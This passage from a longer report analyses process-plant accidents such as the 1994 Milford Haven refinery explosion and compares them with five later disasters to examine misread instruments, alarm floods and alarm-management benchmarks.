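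Later accounts often omit this qualification. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that the two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. A review of alarms in satellite control rooms, *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021), reports that 275 alarms were active before the explosion and that 87 per cent of them were high priority. However, the 87 per cent refers to all the alarms configured in the system, whether or not they went off that day.

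At 12:56 p.m., 27 minutes before the explosion, an alarm signalled a high liquid level in the flare drum. It was the most direct warning of the coming failure, but the investigators found nobody who had seen it. It had come in on the same list as hundreds of other alarms.

### The pumps at the flare drum

A change the refinery made in 1991 affected what the operators could have done about the 12:56 alarm. Until then, pumps had automatically emptied the flare drum into a slops tank, a large tank for waste hydrocarbons, at about 221 cubic metres an hour. Reprocessing the slops cost money, and some of the hydrocarbon was lost, so the company rerouted the liquid to the recovery section of the cracking unit. That section could accept only 7 to 9 cubic metres an hour, and the pumps returned the rest of their flow to the drum.

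The time needed to empty the drum is its volume divided by the pumping rate. It rose from less than 30 minutes to more than 15 hours. A liquid volume of about 108 cubic metres fits both figures:

108 ÷ 221 = 0.49 hours, or 29 minutes

108 ÷ 7 = 15.4 hours

In ordinary operation the flare drum receives little liquid and the slower rate is enough. In an upset the difference is large. Suppose that liquid enters the drum at 60 cubic metres an hour. The old system would have removed it as fast as it arrived. With the new one pumping out 9 cubic metres an hour, 51 accumulate every hour, and an empty drum is full in just over two hours. (The inflow of 60 is invented, since no meter recorded the real one.)

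The old route to the slops tank still existed, but someone had to open a valve by hand to use it. In the 27 minutes after the alarm, the old system could have pumped out 99 cubic metres, close to the whole contents of the drum, while the new one could pump out only about 4. An operator who saw the alarm at once, knew about the hand valve and had someone near it might still have prevented the explosion, provided that liquid was not flowing into the drum too quickly.

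According to Direction risques chimiques, nobody at the refinery had ever switched from the new route to the old one, and there was no written procedure for when to do it. The company had trusted its staff to make the decision in time, but by 1994 the staff had forgotten that the option existed.

Accounts differ on whether anyone had examined the change for hazards. The Health and Safety Executive says the modification was made without assessing its possible consequences, while the Joint Research Centre states that no recorded assessment was available. Direction risques chimiques mentions hazard studies held after the modification, but says they did not look closely at the difference in pumping times. On any of these accounts, nobody had worked out what the smaller flow would mean in an upset. Liquid from the flare drum was also involved in a 2011 disaster at the same refinery. The site had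 rerouted the liquid to a storage tank without documenting the change, and the tank exploded, killing four people, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2023).

### Faulty instruments

After the accident, investigators tested 39 of the unit's control loops and found faults in 24 of them (62 per cent), which shows that valve B was not an isolated defect. The Joint Research Centre says the tests covered instruments whose incorrect behaviour had contributed to the accident, so the percentage does not indicate the condition of the refinery as a whole. Direction risques chimiques attributes the faults to insufficient inspection and maintenance.

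Poor maintenance makes individual readings wrong, as with the flow indication near valve B, and can also make operators slower to believe readings that are right. Someone who works with unreliable instruments every day can easily blame a failed level transmitter when a splitter reads empty but ought to be full. There is no direct evidence that the operators at Milford Haven reasoned this way, but the crew at Three Mile Island did something similar when they discounted a hot drain pipe because it had been hot for weeks.

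### Managers at the controls

More people, including managers, came to help as the morning went on, but they were drawn into running the plant and dealing with immediate problems, such as getting the compressor started. Nobody was left to ask why the debutaniser was still full after several hours. The extra people would have been most useful working on that question, because it required time away from the alarms.

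*The Management of Organisational Change* (Kletz, 2003), by the process safety specialist Trevor Kletz, describes the same problem at an ethylene plant. During a start-up, a shift team began feeding cold liquid to a distillation column at 2 a.m. A liquid level should have appeared at the bottom within two hours, but problems elsewhere distracted the team, and they did not notice until 7 a.m. that none had. By then the top of the column was at −82°C instead of the usual −20°C, and the level in the drum that collected liquid from the top had risen from zero to full scale in ten minutes. Both were signs that the column had flooded and that the flare drum would flood next.

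Each shift had two professional engineers in addition to the usual team, but no one had decided whether they should advise, give orders or keep an overview. They got involved in the details of the other problems. Nobody examined the column thoroughly until noon, when they found its level indicator disconnected and the valves to the flare drum's level instruments closed. Liquid had already reached the flare stack, which cracked in the cold and caught fire.

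Kletz does not describe an alarm flood. The two level alarms on the flare drum never went off, and the team still took ten hours to discover that the column was full. Distraction by other work was enough to delay them, at least when the instrument readings were falsely reassuring.

### How much the alarm flood explains

Milford Haven has become a standard example of bad alarm design. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page for industry, cites its "barrage of alarms for five hours". Other analyses give the alarms less weight. Direction risques chimiques lists them fourth among six causes, and Marsh counts the alarm flood as one of four critical factors, along with the valve, the slower pumps and an outlet pipe that was unfit for liquid.

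The flood of alarms is the best explanation for why operators missed the flare drum alarm at 12:56. A new alarm came every two or three seconds and nearly all of them were ranked high priority, so operators could have picked out that one only by luck.

The alarms explain less about valve B. The splitter read empty for four hours, and an operator could have checked that reading at any time. Acknowledging alarms took attention that the operators needed for working out the cause. But even with a quiet alarm list, the control system would have indicated that the valve was open, the nearby instrument would have indicated flow, and no single display would have shown the levels of both columns. A calmer crew would have had a better chance of noticing the contradiction, though how much better is hard to judge from a single accident.

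The pump change at the flare drum had nothing to do with what the operators believed, but it may have affected the outcome. With the original pumps, the same stuck valve and misunderstanding might have led only to a full slops tank and a lot of hydrocarbon to reprocess, if less than 221 cubic metres an hour was entering the drum. Nobody measured that flow.

Corrosion probably made little difference. Rust had thinned an elbow in the pipe, and Process Engineering reported that the pipe broke there. But Direction risques chimiques concluded that the force of the liquid would have broken a sound pipe too.

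The Health and Safety Executive lists the attempts to keep the cracking unit running among the failures. A controlled shutdown at any time that morning would have cut off the supply of liquid and gas, even if the operators had not diagnosed the problem correctly. Kerin argued in the Chemical Processing podcast that the staff were trying to handle an emergency in the rest of the refinery while keeping this unit in normal production, and that most people could not do both. She also pointed out that shutting a unit down is sometimes more dangerous than running it, so operators need guidance in advance on when to stop. The investigators recommended training on when to shut a unit down.

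A critical process controller, separate from the main control system, provided automatic trips and alarms for three areas that the company had identified as critical to safety. According to the Joint Research Centre, these were the main reaction system, the wet gas compressor and the power recovery train, which draws energy from the unit's hot exhaust gas. The controller did not cover the debutaniser or the flare drum, so when they overfilled, only the operators could stop the feed.

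## Five further accidents compared, 1987 to 2025

At Three Mile Island, Milford Haven and Texas City, operators misunderstood the state of the process for hours, although other readings contradicted their view. Official investigators have described similar mistakes at other plants. In four of the five accidents below, people in the control room misjudged what a vessel contained or where liquid was going. The fifth, at a Shell plant in 2025, began when an engineer selected the wrong valve on a screen.

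### BP Grangemouth, 1987

On 22 March 1987 a pressure vessel burst at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. The explosion killed a contractor and threw a nearly 3-tonne piece of steel 1 kilometre. The vessel was part of a hydrocracker, a unit that uses hydrogen to break heavy, waxy oils into lighter ones. Oil and hydrogen flowed from the reactors into a high-pressure separator at 155 bar, about 155 times atmospheric pressure. The oil then drained through a control valve into a low-pressure separator, which normally ran at 9 bar. As long as some oil remained in the high-pressure separator, hydrogen could not follow it through the valve.

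The unit was on standby that morning and little new oil was arriving. The high-pressure separator had two level gauges. Many operators distrusted the float gauge because wax sometimes solidified inside it in cold weather, and preferred a nucleonic gauge, which senses liquid with radiation but covered only 0.9 metres in the middle of the float gauge's 3.6-metre range. According to HSE's *The fires and explosion at BP Oil (Grangemouth) Refinery Ltd* (1989), the control room operator ignored the falling float reading and relied on the nucleonic chart, which showed a steady 10 per cent. The chart's pen was out of adjustment, so a reading of 10 per cent meant zero.

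HSE's figures for the two gauges fit a simple conversion:

equivalent float reading = 38 + 0.25 × nucleonic reading

A true nucleonic reading of 10 per cent would have corresponded to 40.5 per cent on the float gauge, or about 22,000 litres. No more than 20 minutes before the explosion, the float gauge read 6 per cent, or about 13,200 litres. With the pen set correctly, the nucleonic gauge would have shown that the level was below its range, but not how far below, because it read zero for any level under 38 per cent on the float gauge.

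By 6:20 a.m., 40 minutes before the explosion, a working low-level alarm had sounded and the operator had acknowledged it. A trip should have closed the valve if the level fell further, but someone had disconnected its wiring about five years earlier, and many operators knew it did not work. The alarm light for that lower level had been on for months until its bulbs failed, and operators regarded it as spurious. HSE calculated that the valve must have been more than 40 per cent open to burst the second vessel. At 40 per cent, the remaining oil would have drained in four minutes and the pressure reached the bursting point 108 seconds later.

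Nobody has explained why the valve was open. The operators denied doing anything that would explain it, and some of their statements did not match the physical evidence. HSE thought someone might have opened it to keep wax from blocking the line, or to put some liquid into the second vessel. Either would have seemed safe to an operator who believed the first vessel was well filled. Comparing the two gauges would have revealed the error, and the trip, had it been connected, would have closed the valve even if the operator had not noticed the error.

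### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield depot, north of London, stored fuel that arrived by pipeline. On 11 December 2005, one of its tanks was filling with petrol at about 550 cubic metres an hour. At about 3:05 a.m. the tank's level gauge stuck at roughly two-thirds full. Petrol began to overflow at about 5:37, and the vapour exploded at 6:01, injuring 43 people. British regulators published an account of the causes, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011).

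The depot's supervisors did not realize that the tank was nearly full because its gauge read too low. The ordinary level alarms used the same gauge, so they did not sound. An independent switch near the top of the tank should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because its test lever lacked the padlock needed to hold it in the working position.

A mass balance would have revealed the fault:

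550 × 2.5 hours = about 1,400 cubic metres

That much petrol had entered the tank while the reading stayed the same. The supervisors could not easily do this calculation, because they did not control that pipeline and had little information about its flow. The gauging system also had only one screen, which could show the full status of just one tank at a time. They may not have formed any belief about this tank during those hours, since the unchanging reading gave them no reason to look at it.

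The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back into service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

On 28 August 2008, operators at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, were restarting a unit that made the insecticide methomyl. The unit had a new control system. A vessel called the residue treater broke down leftover methomyl in solvent. Operators were supposed to fill it with clean solvent and heat it first, so that the methomyl would decompose gradually as it arrived. That night they fed methomyl into the treater without this preparation. The methomyl accumulated, then decomposed in a runaway reaction, and the vessel exploded.

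A few minutes earlier the board operator had noticed that the pressure was too high and rising. He suspected a problem with the vent and asked two outside operators to check. Both died from their injuries.

In its 2011 report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that Bayer had restarted the unit before the new control system was fully tuned, with an outdated written procedure and operators who had too little training on the new screens. Operators had also bypassed the interlock that should have blocked the feed until the treater was hot enough. The pressure reading could not show how much methomyl the liquid contained, but a laboratory sample would have.

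It is hard to say how much the unfamiliar screens contributed. Operators had also bypassed the interlock in earlier start-ups, because the treater's heater was too weak. The old control system therefore would not have protected them from this error either.

### BP-Husky Toledo, 2022

The refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had been in difficulty for almost a day when two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire on 20 September 2022. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the trouble to an instrument that measured the water level at the bottom of a drum that collected naphtha from the crude oil tower. The refinery had replaced the instrument that summer. Water now began to spill into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69 per cent instead of 100 per cent, and nobody had told the operators. On the evening of 19 September the reading rose to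 69 per cent and stayed there while water flowed into the units downstream.

The next morning, relief valves opened and a pipe vibrated until a drain line broke off. The refinery shut down the naphtha hydrotreater, where the leak occurred, and bypassed the coker gas plant, which uses naphtha to remove sulphur compounds from gas. The crude oil tower kept running but could now send its naphtha to only one place.

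At about 5:40 p.m. the level in the naphtha drum rose from 65 to 89 per cent in less than two minutes. The board operators feared that liquid would reach a compressor and trip it. One of them noticed that a feed drum beyond the gas plant was only about 36 per cent full. The operator later told investigators, "Even though it's down, we can store the feed in there."

But the day shift had closed the valve between the gas plant's tower and that feed drum, and the night shift did not know. The naphtha filled the tower up to the gas inlet, then ran through the gas plant's open bypass line into the fuel gas drum, which supplied the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally contained only gas.

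At 6:16 p.m. a board operator saw the level alarm for the fuel gas drum and sent outside operators to look. They found the liquid above the top of the sight glass, and the board operator told them to drain the drum as fast as they could. One of the small valves they opened was at a level transmitter that worked by pressure difference. Opening it made the transmitter read zero, as if the drum were emptying, although the drum was still full. The brothers then removed a flange and released naphtha onto the ground, but nobody in the control room knew this. The vapour caught fire at 6:46. At 7:04 a board operator finally realized where the liquid was coming from and closed the valve.

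The control system recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m.:

719 minutes × 60 ÷ 3,712 = 11.6 seconds per alarm

Alarms came more slowly than in the last minutes at Milford Haven, but the alarm flood lasted twelve hours. A high-pressure alarm for the crude oil tower stayed on for about eight of those hours. The CSB concluded that with fewer alarms the night shift might have found the overflow in time to stop it.

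The alarms explain the slow diagnosis better than the decision to use the gas plant, which depended on what the night shift knew about the valves. Managers had also met that afternoon and discussed shutting down the crude oil tower or recirculating its oil without fresh feed, but decided against both for the time being. One of them wrote an email summarizing the discussion but never sent it, and the night shift's coordinator told investigators that he had "no technical guidance on how to operate it".

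Checking the feed drum's level could have corrected the operators' belief. The valve in front of the drum was closed, so the level could not have risen as naphtha flowed into the gas plant. According to the CSB, the refinery has since changed its alarm policy and now analyses alarm floods daily and monthly.

### Shell Polymers Monaca, 2025

Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, has seven furnaces that convert ethane into ethylene, a raw material for plastics. On 4 June 2025 workers were returning Furnace 5 to service after cleaning out coke, a solid carbon residue. Two motor-operated valves in series separated the furnace from a quench tower, which contained flammable gas from four other furnaces already running. The pilot flames in Furnace 5 were burning, so at this stage at least one of the two valves had to stay closed.

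Before the explosion at Shell, a process control engineer who had never done the task was supposed to open the tower-side valve. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a blog's account of the CSB's final report, the screen showed a logic diagram from the safety system with three valves, whose tags ended in 511, 512 and 513. The furnace-side valve was near the top and the tower-side valve near the bottom. When the engineer entered debug mode, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top, and the engineer opened the furnace-side valve by mistake. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports that the screen had no clear labels and no confirmation step.

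An alarm went off when the valve began to move. Its description differed from the one for the intended valve only in the last digit. The operators knew that a valve was due to open, so they acknowledged the alarm and did nothing more. The tower-side valve was then opened as planned, and gas flowed back into the furnace. More than 600 pounds (270 kilograms) accumulated there, according to Frazier's *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell’s ethane cracker* (2026). The gas exploded about six minutes after the mistaken command. Nobody was injured, and CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) gives the damage as $95 million.

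This was primarily a slip, in which the engineer knew which valve to open but clicked on another. WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026) reports that the engineer opened both valves inadvertently, but according to the more detailed account by Bureaucracy Times, the engineer meant to open the tower-side valve. Because of the slip, the people involved evidently thought the furnace-side valve was still closed when the tower-side valve opened. That false belief lasted for minutes, compared with hours at Milford Haven.

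Shell had identified backflow of gas as a potentially fatal hazard and relied on 11 administrative controls to prevent it. All of them depended on people knowing and following the company's rules, so one inexperienced person could cause several to fail at once. In its hazard analysis, Shell had counted on operators responding to a high-methane alarm and using a start-up procedure, but on the day of the explosion the alarm was suppressed and the workers were not using that procedure.

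The company that licensed the furnace design to Shell had also provided engineered protections, including a set of keys that allowed the valves to open only in the right order and a system that closed the furnace-side valve automatically when it detected signs of backflow. Shell had not set them up for this arrangement of valves. Its analysts had decided that adding engineering controls would be "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction". After the explosion, Shell added logic that keeps the tower-side valve shut if someone has opened the furnace-side valve by mistake.

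### The eight accidents side by side

| Accident | What operators believed | What was true | What sustained the belief | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The cooling system had too much water | Coolant was escaping through a relief valve | High pressurizer level, training, a light that showed only the command signal | Falling pressure, hot drain pipe |
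| Grangemouth, 1987 | The high-pressure separator held enough oil | It was nearly empty | A misadjusted pen on the trusted gauge | The float gauge and its low-level alarm |
| Milford Haven, 1994 | Naphtha was leaving the debutaniser | The outlet valve was stuck shut | Command signal, faulty flow reading | Empty vessel downstream, mass balance |
| Texas City, 2005 | The tower's level was low and falling | The tower was overfilling | Badly calibrated transmitter, experience of levels dropping during heating | Comparing inflow with outflow |
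| Buncefield, 2005 | The tank still had room, if anyone considered it | It was full and then overflowing | Stuck gauge, silent alarms | Mass balance |
| Bayer CropScience, 2008 | The vent was causing the high pressure | Methomyl was decomposing out of control | Skipped preparation, poor training on a new system | A laboratory sample |
| Toledo, 2022 | The idle gas plant could store naphtha | Its outlet was closed and its bypass led to the fuel gas drum | Poor handover, alarm flood | The feed drum's level, mass balance |
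| Monaca, 2025 | The furnace-side valve was closed | It was open | Nearly identical valve tags and alarm texts | Reading the last digit of the alarm |

False level readings misled operators at Grangemouth, Texas City and Buncefield, so better level instruments would have helped there, but they would have done little at Bayer or Monaca. A mass balance could have exposed the error at Milford Haven, Texas City, Buncefield and Toledo. It would have been difficult at Grangemouth because no meter measured the flow between the two separators.

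Alarm floods occurred at Three Mile Island, Milford Haven and Toledo. At Grangemouth and Monaca, the operators acknowledged a single important alarm without acting on it, and at Buncefield the alarms never sounded. Reducing the number of alarms would not have solved the problems at the last three sites.

No automatic device prevented the disaster in any of the eight accidents. Some plants had no suitable device, and in others the device had failed or people had disconnected, bypassed or overridden it.

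### Accident reports as evidence

Automatic protection failed in all eight cases, but these cases are little help in judging how reliable it is, because serious accidents happen only when every protection has failed or was missing. If the trip at Grangemouth had closed the valve, there would have been no explosion for HSE to investigate.

The same selection affects what the reports say about operators. Suppose that level gauges stick 1,000 times at a group of plants. Operators notice the fault 980 times, and 2 of the 20 cases they miss end in an explosion. Investigators then write two reports about operators who trusted a stuck gauge. Someone who reads only those reports will not learn that operators caught the fault 98 per cent of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

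Reports do sometimes mention occasions when things went better. About two years before the Grangemouth explosion, an operator heard gas surging into the low-pressure separator, and the control room operator closed the valve in time. Nobody reported the incident to supervisors or managers. At Monaca, Shell had performed essentially the same valve operation successfully 19 times before the explosion. That record was less reassuring than it may have looked. If the chance of failure had been 1 in 10 each time, the chance of 19 successes in a row would still have been:

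0.9¹⁹ = 0.135, or about 1 in 7

Investigators counted the attempts at this plant because it had an explosion, and they did not count similar operations at plants that had no accident, so their count also does not establish that the task fails once in 20 attempts.

Without such counts, accident reports cannot show how much a factor raises the risk. Alarm floods occurred in three of these eight accidents. If they also occur in three out of eight upsets that end safely, the accidents are no evidence that alarm floods make a disaster more likely.

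Investigators also know the outcome, so they can see which of several hundred readings mattered. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told the outcome of an event judged that outcome more likely than people who had not. The Grangemouth operator had reason to doubt the float gauge, because the morning was cold and wax had made the gauge unreliable in cold weather before. It is obvious only in hindsight that the operator should have believed it. Statements about what operators would have done under better conditions are especially uncertain, so the CSB was right to write only that the Toledo crew "might" have found the overflow with fewer alarms.

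Investigators also have more trouble establishing what operators believed than what the equipment did. Two people at Grangemouth changed control settings after the explosion and confirmed this only several months later. HSE's investigation led to a prosecution and a £500,000 fine for the hydrocracker explosion, which may have made witnesses cautious. US law keeps the CSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses there have somewhat less reason to hold back.

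Investigators still have a good argument for studying single accidents. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* argues that analysing disasters is necessary to find their causes and prevent similar ones. One case can establish that a mechanism exists. The overfilled tower at Texas City proved that a level transmitter can show a falling level while the real level rises, and an engineer can act on that without knowing how often it happens.

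Physical evidence can also support conclusions without relying on anyone's memory. HSE worked out the bursting pressure at Grangemouth from the flight of the fragments, and the result agreed with a separate calculation of the vessel's strength. In a near miss at Toledo in 2019, naphtha overflowed from the gas plant into the fuel gas drum by the same route as in 2022, although the gas plant's outlet was open. The closed outlet in 2022 was therefore probably not necessary for the overflow, though it made it faster.

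The CSB also quotes Trevor Kletz's view that industrial accidents occur because people "do not use available knowledge". Grangemouth and Monaca both support this view. At Monaca, Shell had identified the danger of backflow before the explosion. At Grangemouth, a safety audit in 1975 had found that the relief valve on the low-pressure separator could not cope with a breakthrough of gas, and that the trip was therefore essential. A second study in 1980 recommended no further pressure relief because it assumed that the trip would work, but someone disconnected the trip about two years later.

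## What alarm logs and surveys of control rooms show

Unlike accident reports, alarm logs also cover plants where nothing goes badly wrong. They show that alarm floods are common and that many are far larger than the published guidelines allow.

### The British survey

After the Milford Haven explosion, the Health and Safety Executive paid for a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) presented early results, and the full report followed in 1998. Donald Campbell Brown, a BP engineer, summarized the early results for his company in *Synopsis* (1997). He reported that the sites visited included four refineries, five chemical plants, three power stations, a pharmaceutical plant, a gas terminal and three engineering head offices.

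Many of the sites had significant problems, and at some, alarms arrived more than once every two minutes on average. Many alarms were repeats, came from equipment that was out of service, or had little significance. Operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly". According to Human Factors 101, the full report concluded that alarm problems like those at Milford Haven were widespread in industry and preventable.

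Later publications give different average rates. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) cites the survey for an industry average of two to four alarms per ten minutes, while Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives five. Five alarms per ten minutes is one every two minutes, so that figure may describe the worse sites.

The survey also used a questionnaire to find out how many alarms were useful. Operators rated each alarm as requiring action, requiring a check, worth noting, of little use, or a nuisance. Atkinson later tested the questionnaire on a training simulator, where 13 qualified operators rated the same 28 alarms. All 13 agreed that one alarm required action. They disagreed about another: two said it required action, three said it required a check, three thought it was worth noting, and five found it of little use.

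Atkinson measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The coefficient was 0.175 in this test and 0.196 in a second test with six operators. Statisticians usually want at least 0.67, even for tentative conclusions. The share of alarms rated useful in a survey may therefore depend heavily on which operators answer.

In a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten, cited by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, only 7 per cent of alarms led operators to act. The other 93 per cent weren't necessarily useless, because operators also use alarms to follow how a process is developing.

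### Later logs

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of oil companies, universities and control system suppliers led by Honeywell, collected alarm logs covering a combined 90 months from 37 operator consoles. Chemical Processing reported a mean of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and a median of 1.77.

Peak alarm rates were much higher. *Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) reports that 60 per cent of the consoles exceeded 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms. The logs came from companies that had joined a group to improve the handling of upsets, so other plants may well have done worse.

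The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives higher averages from a vendor, Matrikon: six alarms per ten minutes in oil and gas, nine in petrochemicals and eight in power generation. These figures are rough at best, since the same table gives power plants 2,000 alarms a day, or almost 14 per ten minutes.

A much larger study from 2025 looked at ships, whose engine rooms have similar automation. Lloyd's Register's *Alarm management volume 2* covers about 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships over roughly 2,000 days. Fewer than half of the ships stayed within a benchmark of 30 alarms an hour, according to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea*, and the highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes. Crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the alarm circuits.

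Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has found similar problems on drilling rigs. Its 2026 *Report on alarm management systems in drillers cabins* describes audits in which several companies had high alarm rates and many standing alarms, which stay on for long periods.

### Where the benchmarks come from

The British survey led directly to the best-known guide to alarm systems, Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), first published in 1999. Atkinson describes the guide as based substantially on the survey report. The American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009 and drew on EEMUA 191, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). ISA-18.2 became the basis for the international standard, IEC 62682.

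| Condition | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running, alarms per ten minutes | Fewer than 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
| Upset, alarms per ten minutes | Fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes is manageable, more than 20 is hard to cope with | Fewer than 10 in any ten minutes |

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead process safety metrics* defines a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five. The surviving record from Milford Haven, with 275 alarms in 10.7 minutes, converts to:

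275 ÷ 10.7 × 10 = 257 alarms per ten minutes

The benchmarks apply to one operator. Split equally between the two operators at Milford Haven, the recorded alarms came to about 128 each per ten minutes, almost 13 times the threshold for a flood. But most of the consortium's consoles had also exceeded 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once in a few months of logs. Rates not far below Milford Haven's are therefore fairly common, and the great majority of such floods must end without a disaster.

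The benchmarks are based largely on the practical experience of the committee members who wrote them, according to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*. Later simulator tests suggest that the benchmarks are conservative, at least for operators whose only task is to answer alarms.

Operators have much to do during an upset besides respond to alarms. *The Alarm System from the Operator's Perspective* (1999) reports that operators at the Scanraff refinery in Sweden made an average of 3.1 actions an hour through the control system in normal running and 52.8 during upsets. If ten alarms also arrive every ten minutes, the operator has 113 things to deal with in an hour, or 32 seconds for each, not counting telephone or radio calls.

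How many alarms an operator can handle also depends on what kind they are. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering compares a stopped pump, which the operator restarts or switches to the spare, with a high tank level, whose cause may take much longer to find. An operator might deal with several alarms like the pump's in ten minutes but only a few like the tank's in an hour.

Even an average alarm rate can be enough to make operators stop paying attention. The Energy Institute reports that operators at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, routinely ignored alarms before a fatal explosion there in 1998. The alarms arrived at 300 to 400 a day, or two to three every ten minutes, which is about the average for the consortium's consoles.

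### Why there are so many alarms

One fault can push many measurements past their limits. Suppose a cooling water pump stops. The flow and pressure after the pump fall, the streams the water was cooling get hotter, and the pressure rises in the vessels they feed. If each measurement has its own alarm, and some have a second alarm at a more extreme value, the operator gets a dozen alarms. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had four parallel sets of reactor protection equipment, each with its own alarms. The station's engineers found that giving one alarm per cause would reduce 696 alarms to 233.

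A chattering alarm goes on and off repeatedly because the measurement hovers around the alarm's limit. If a level alarm is set at 80 per cent and ripples make the reading swing between 79.5 and 80.5, every swing produces a new alarm. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant from the British survey where one alarm went off 921 times in a week. That averages 132 times a day, while EEMUA's goal is fewer than 144 a day for all of an operator's alarms combined.

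Many alarms also have limits that suit only steady running. During a start-up, vessels are still empty and cold, so low-level and low-temperature alarms go off even though nothing is wrong. A low-flow alarm sounds when workers stop a pump for repairs. At Sizewell B, the number of alarms rose and fell with the working day and week because routine maintenance set off many of them.

Computers made it easy to add alarms, as at Milford Haven. On an older panel, each alarm needed its own window and wiring, but in a distributed control system an engineer can add one by typing a limit into a settings page. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* describes a platform with over 10,000 alarms on about 5,000 measuring points, and Hewitt and Andow put the total for a large refinery complex at up to 250,000.

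### How plants reduce alarms

Engineers usually begin by reviewing the configured alarms one by one, a process called rationalization. Under HSE's principles, every alarm should be useful, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If nobody can name a response, the engineers delete the alarm or turn it into a message that needs no acknowledgement. They also review the priority of each alarm they keep. EEMUA recommends ranking about 5 per cent of alarms as high priority, but the actual share is 35 per cent in Matrikon's figures.

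Chattering has simple technical remedies. With a deadband, a level alarm that sounds at 80 per cent does not reset until the level falls below, say, 78, so small ripples cannot set it off again. A short delay before the alarm sounds has a similar effect.

Drax, a coal-fired power station in England, used automatic shelving, which temporarily takes an alarm out of service. If an alarm occurred more than ten times in five minutes, the system shelved it for 20 minutes. If the alarm then recurred too often again during a 20-minute trial, the system shelved it for 40 minutes, and it kept doubling the time up to a maximum of 640 minutes, or ten hours and 40 minutes. Shelved alarms changed colour on the list so that operators could identify them, but they could not warn of a new problem while shelved.

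Other systems suppress alarms according to the plant's mode. When a furnace shuts down, for example, software can disable the alarms that are bound to follow and restore them at the next start-up. If the software misidentifies the mode, it may hide an alarm that matters. Engineers can also group related alarms so that the operator sees one alarm per group, though operators at Sizewell B, which used this method, did not much like it.

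The results vary widely:

| Site | Change | Result | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrochemical plant in the British survey | Removed 25% of alarms and altered another 15% | Average rate fell by 26%; standing alarms fell from 30 to 8 | Survey, quoted by the Energy Institute |
| Sizewell B | Suppression by plant state, grouping and shelving | 730 alarms a day needing attention instead of an estimated 6,500 | Plant's owner |
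| One unit at BP's Grangemouth refinery | Suppression by plant state | 18% fewer alarms in one trip and 23.5% fewer in another | BP |
| A fired heater | Suppression by plant state | 14 alarms in a trip instead of 176 | Software vendor |

The last two rows concern the same ProSys software. The vendor's example, a single heater, shows a cut of 92 per cent, several times what BP measured in its own trial on a whole refinery unit. A heater may be an easier case, and the vendor had an incentive to pick its best result. Vendors' percentages are therefore poor predictors of what another plant will achieve.

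A plant can cut its alarms by a large percentage and still have many left. The petrochemical plant started at about one alarm a minute, so after the 26 per cent cut its operators still had more than seven every ten minutes. It could probably have achieved a larger cut by dealing with the nine alarms that had produced 85 per cent of the activity. At Sizewell B, most of the missing alarms had only moved to a separate list of "information alarms", which still received 5,970 a day.

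Rationalization has improved alarm rates more in normal operation than during alarm floods. Hewitt and Andow report huge improvements in normal rates and find that plants can sustain EEMUA's targets for them. But peak rates were not closely related to how thoroughly a site had reviewed its alarms. One would expect this if engineers review alarms individually, because a hundred alarms that each have a good purpose and a defined response can still go off together in an upset.

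### Fewer alarms and better diagnosis

These results all count alarms and do not measure whether operators understood the plant better. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, an overview of alarm measurements, finds that most standards and guidelines concentrate on the number of alarms and only a few consider how operators respond. A plant can meet all the numerical targets while its operators misunderstand the alarms.

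Stanton and colleagues reviewed the evidence on alarm reduction and found that reducing alarms had not improved operators' performance as expected. In one study they discuss, operators took longer to bring the plant under control when a new system removed 80 per cent of the alarms. Their explanation is that apparently redundant alarms help operators follow events. At Milford Haven, for instance, a low-level alarm on the naphtha splitter would have repeated what the screen already showed, but it could have helped someone suspect the valve upstream. The study of the new system is weak evidence against alarm reduction, though, because the system also changed how the display coded alarms.

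An effect on accidents would be even harder to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant has a major accident once in 2,000 years of operation and that better alarms halve the risk. Over ten years, 200 plants with improved alarms would have an average of half an accident, compared with an average of one at 200 similar plants that changed nothing. Chance would easily hide that difference.

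## Theories of why operators misread automated plants

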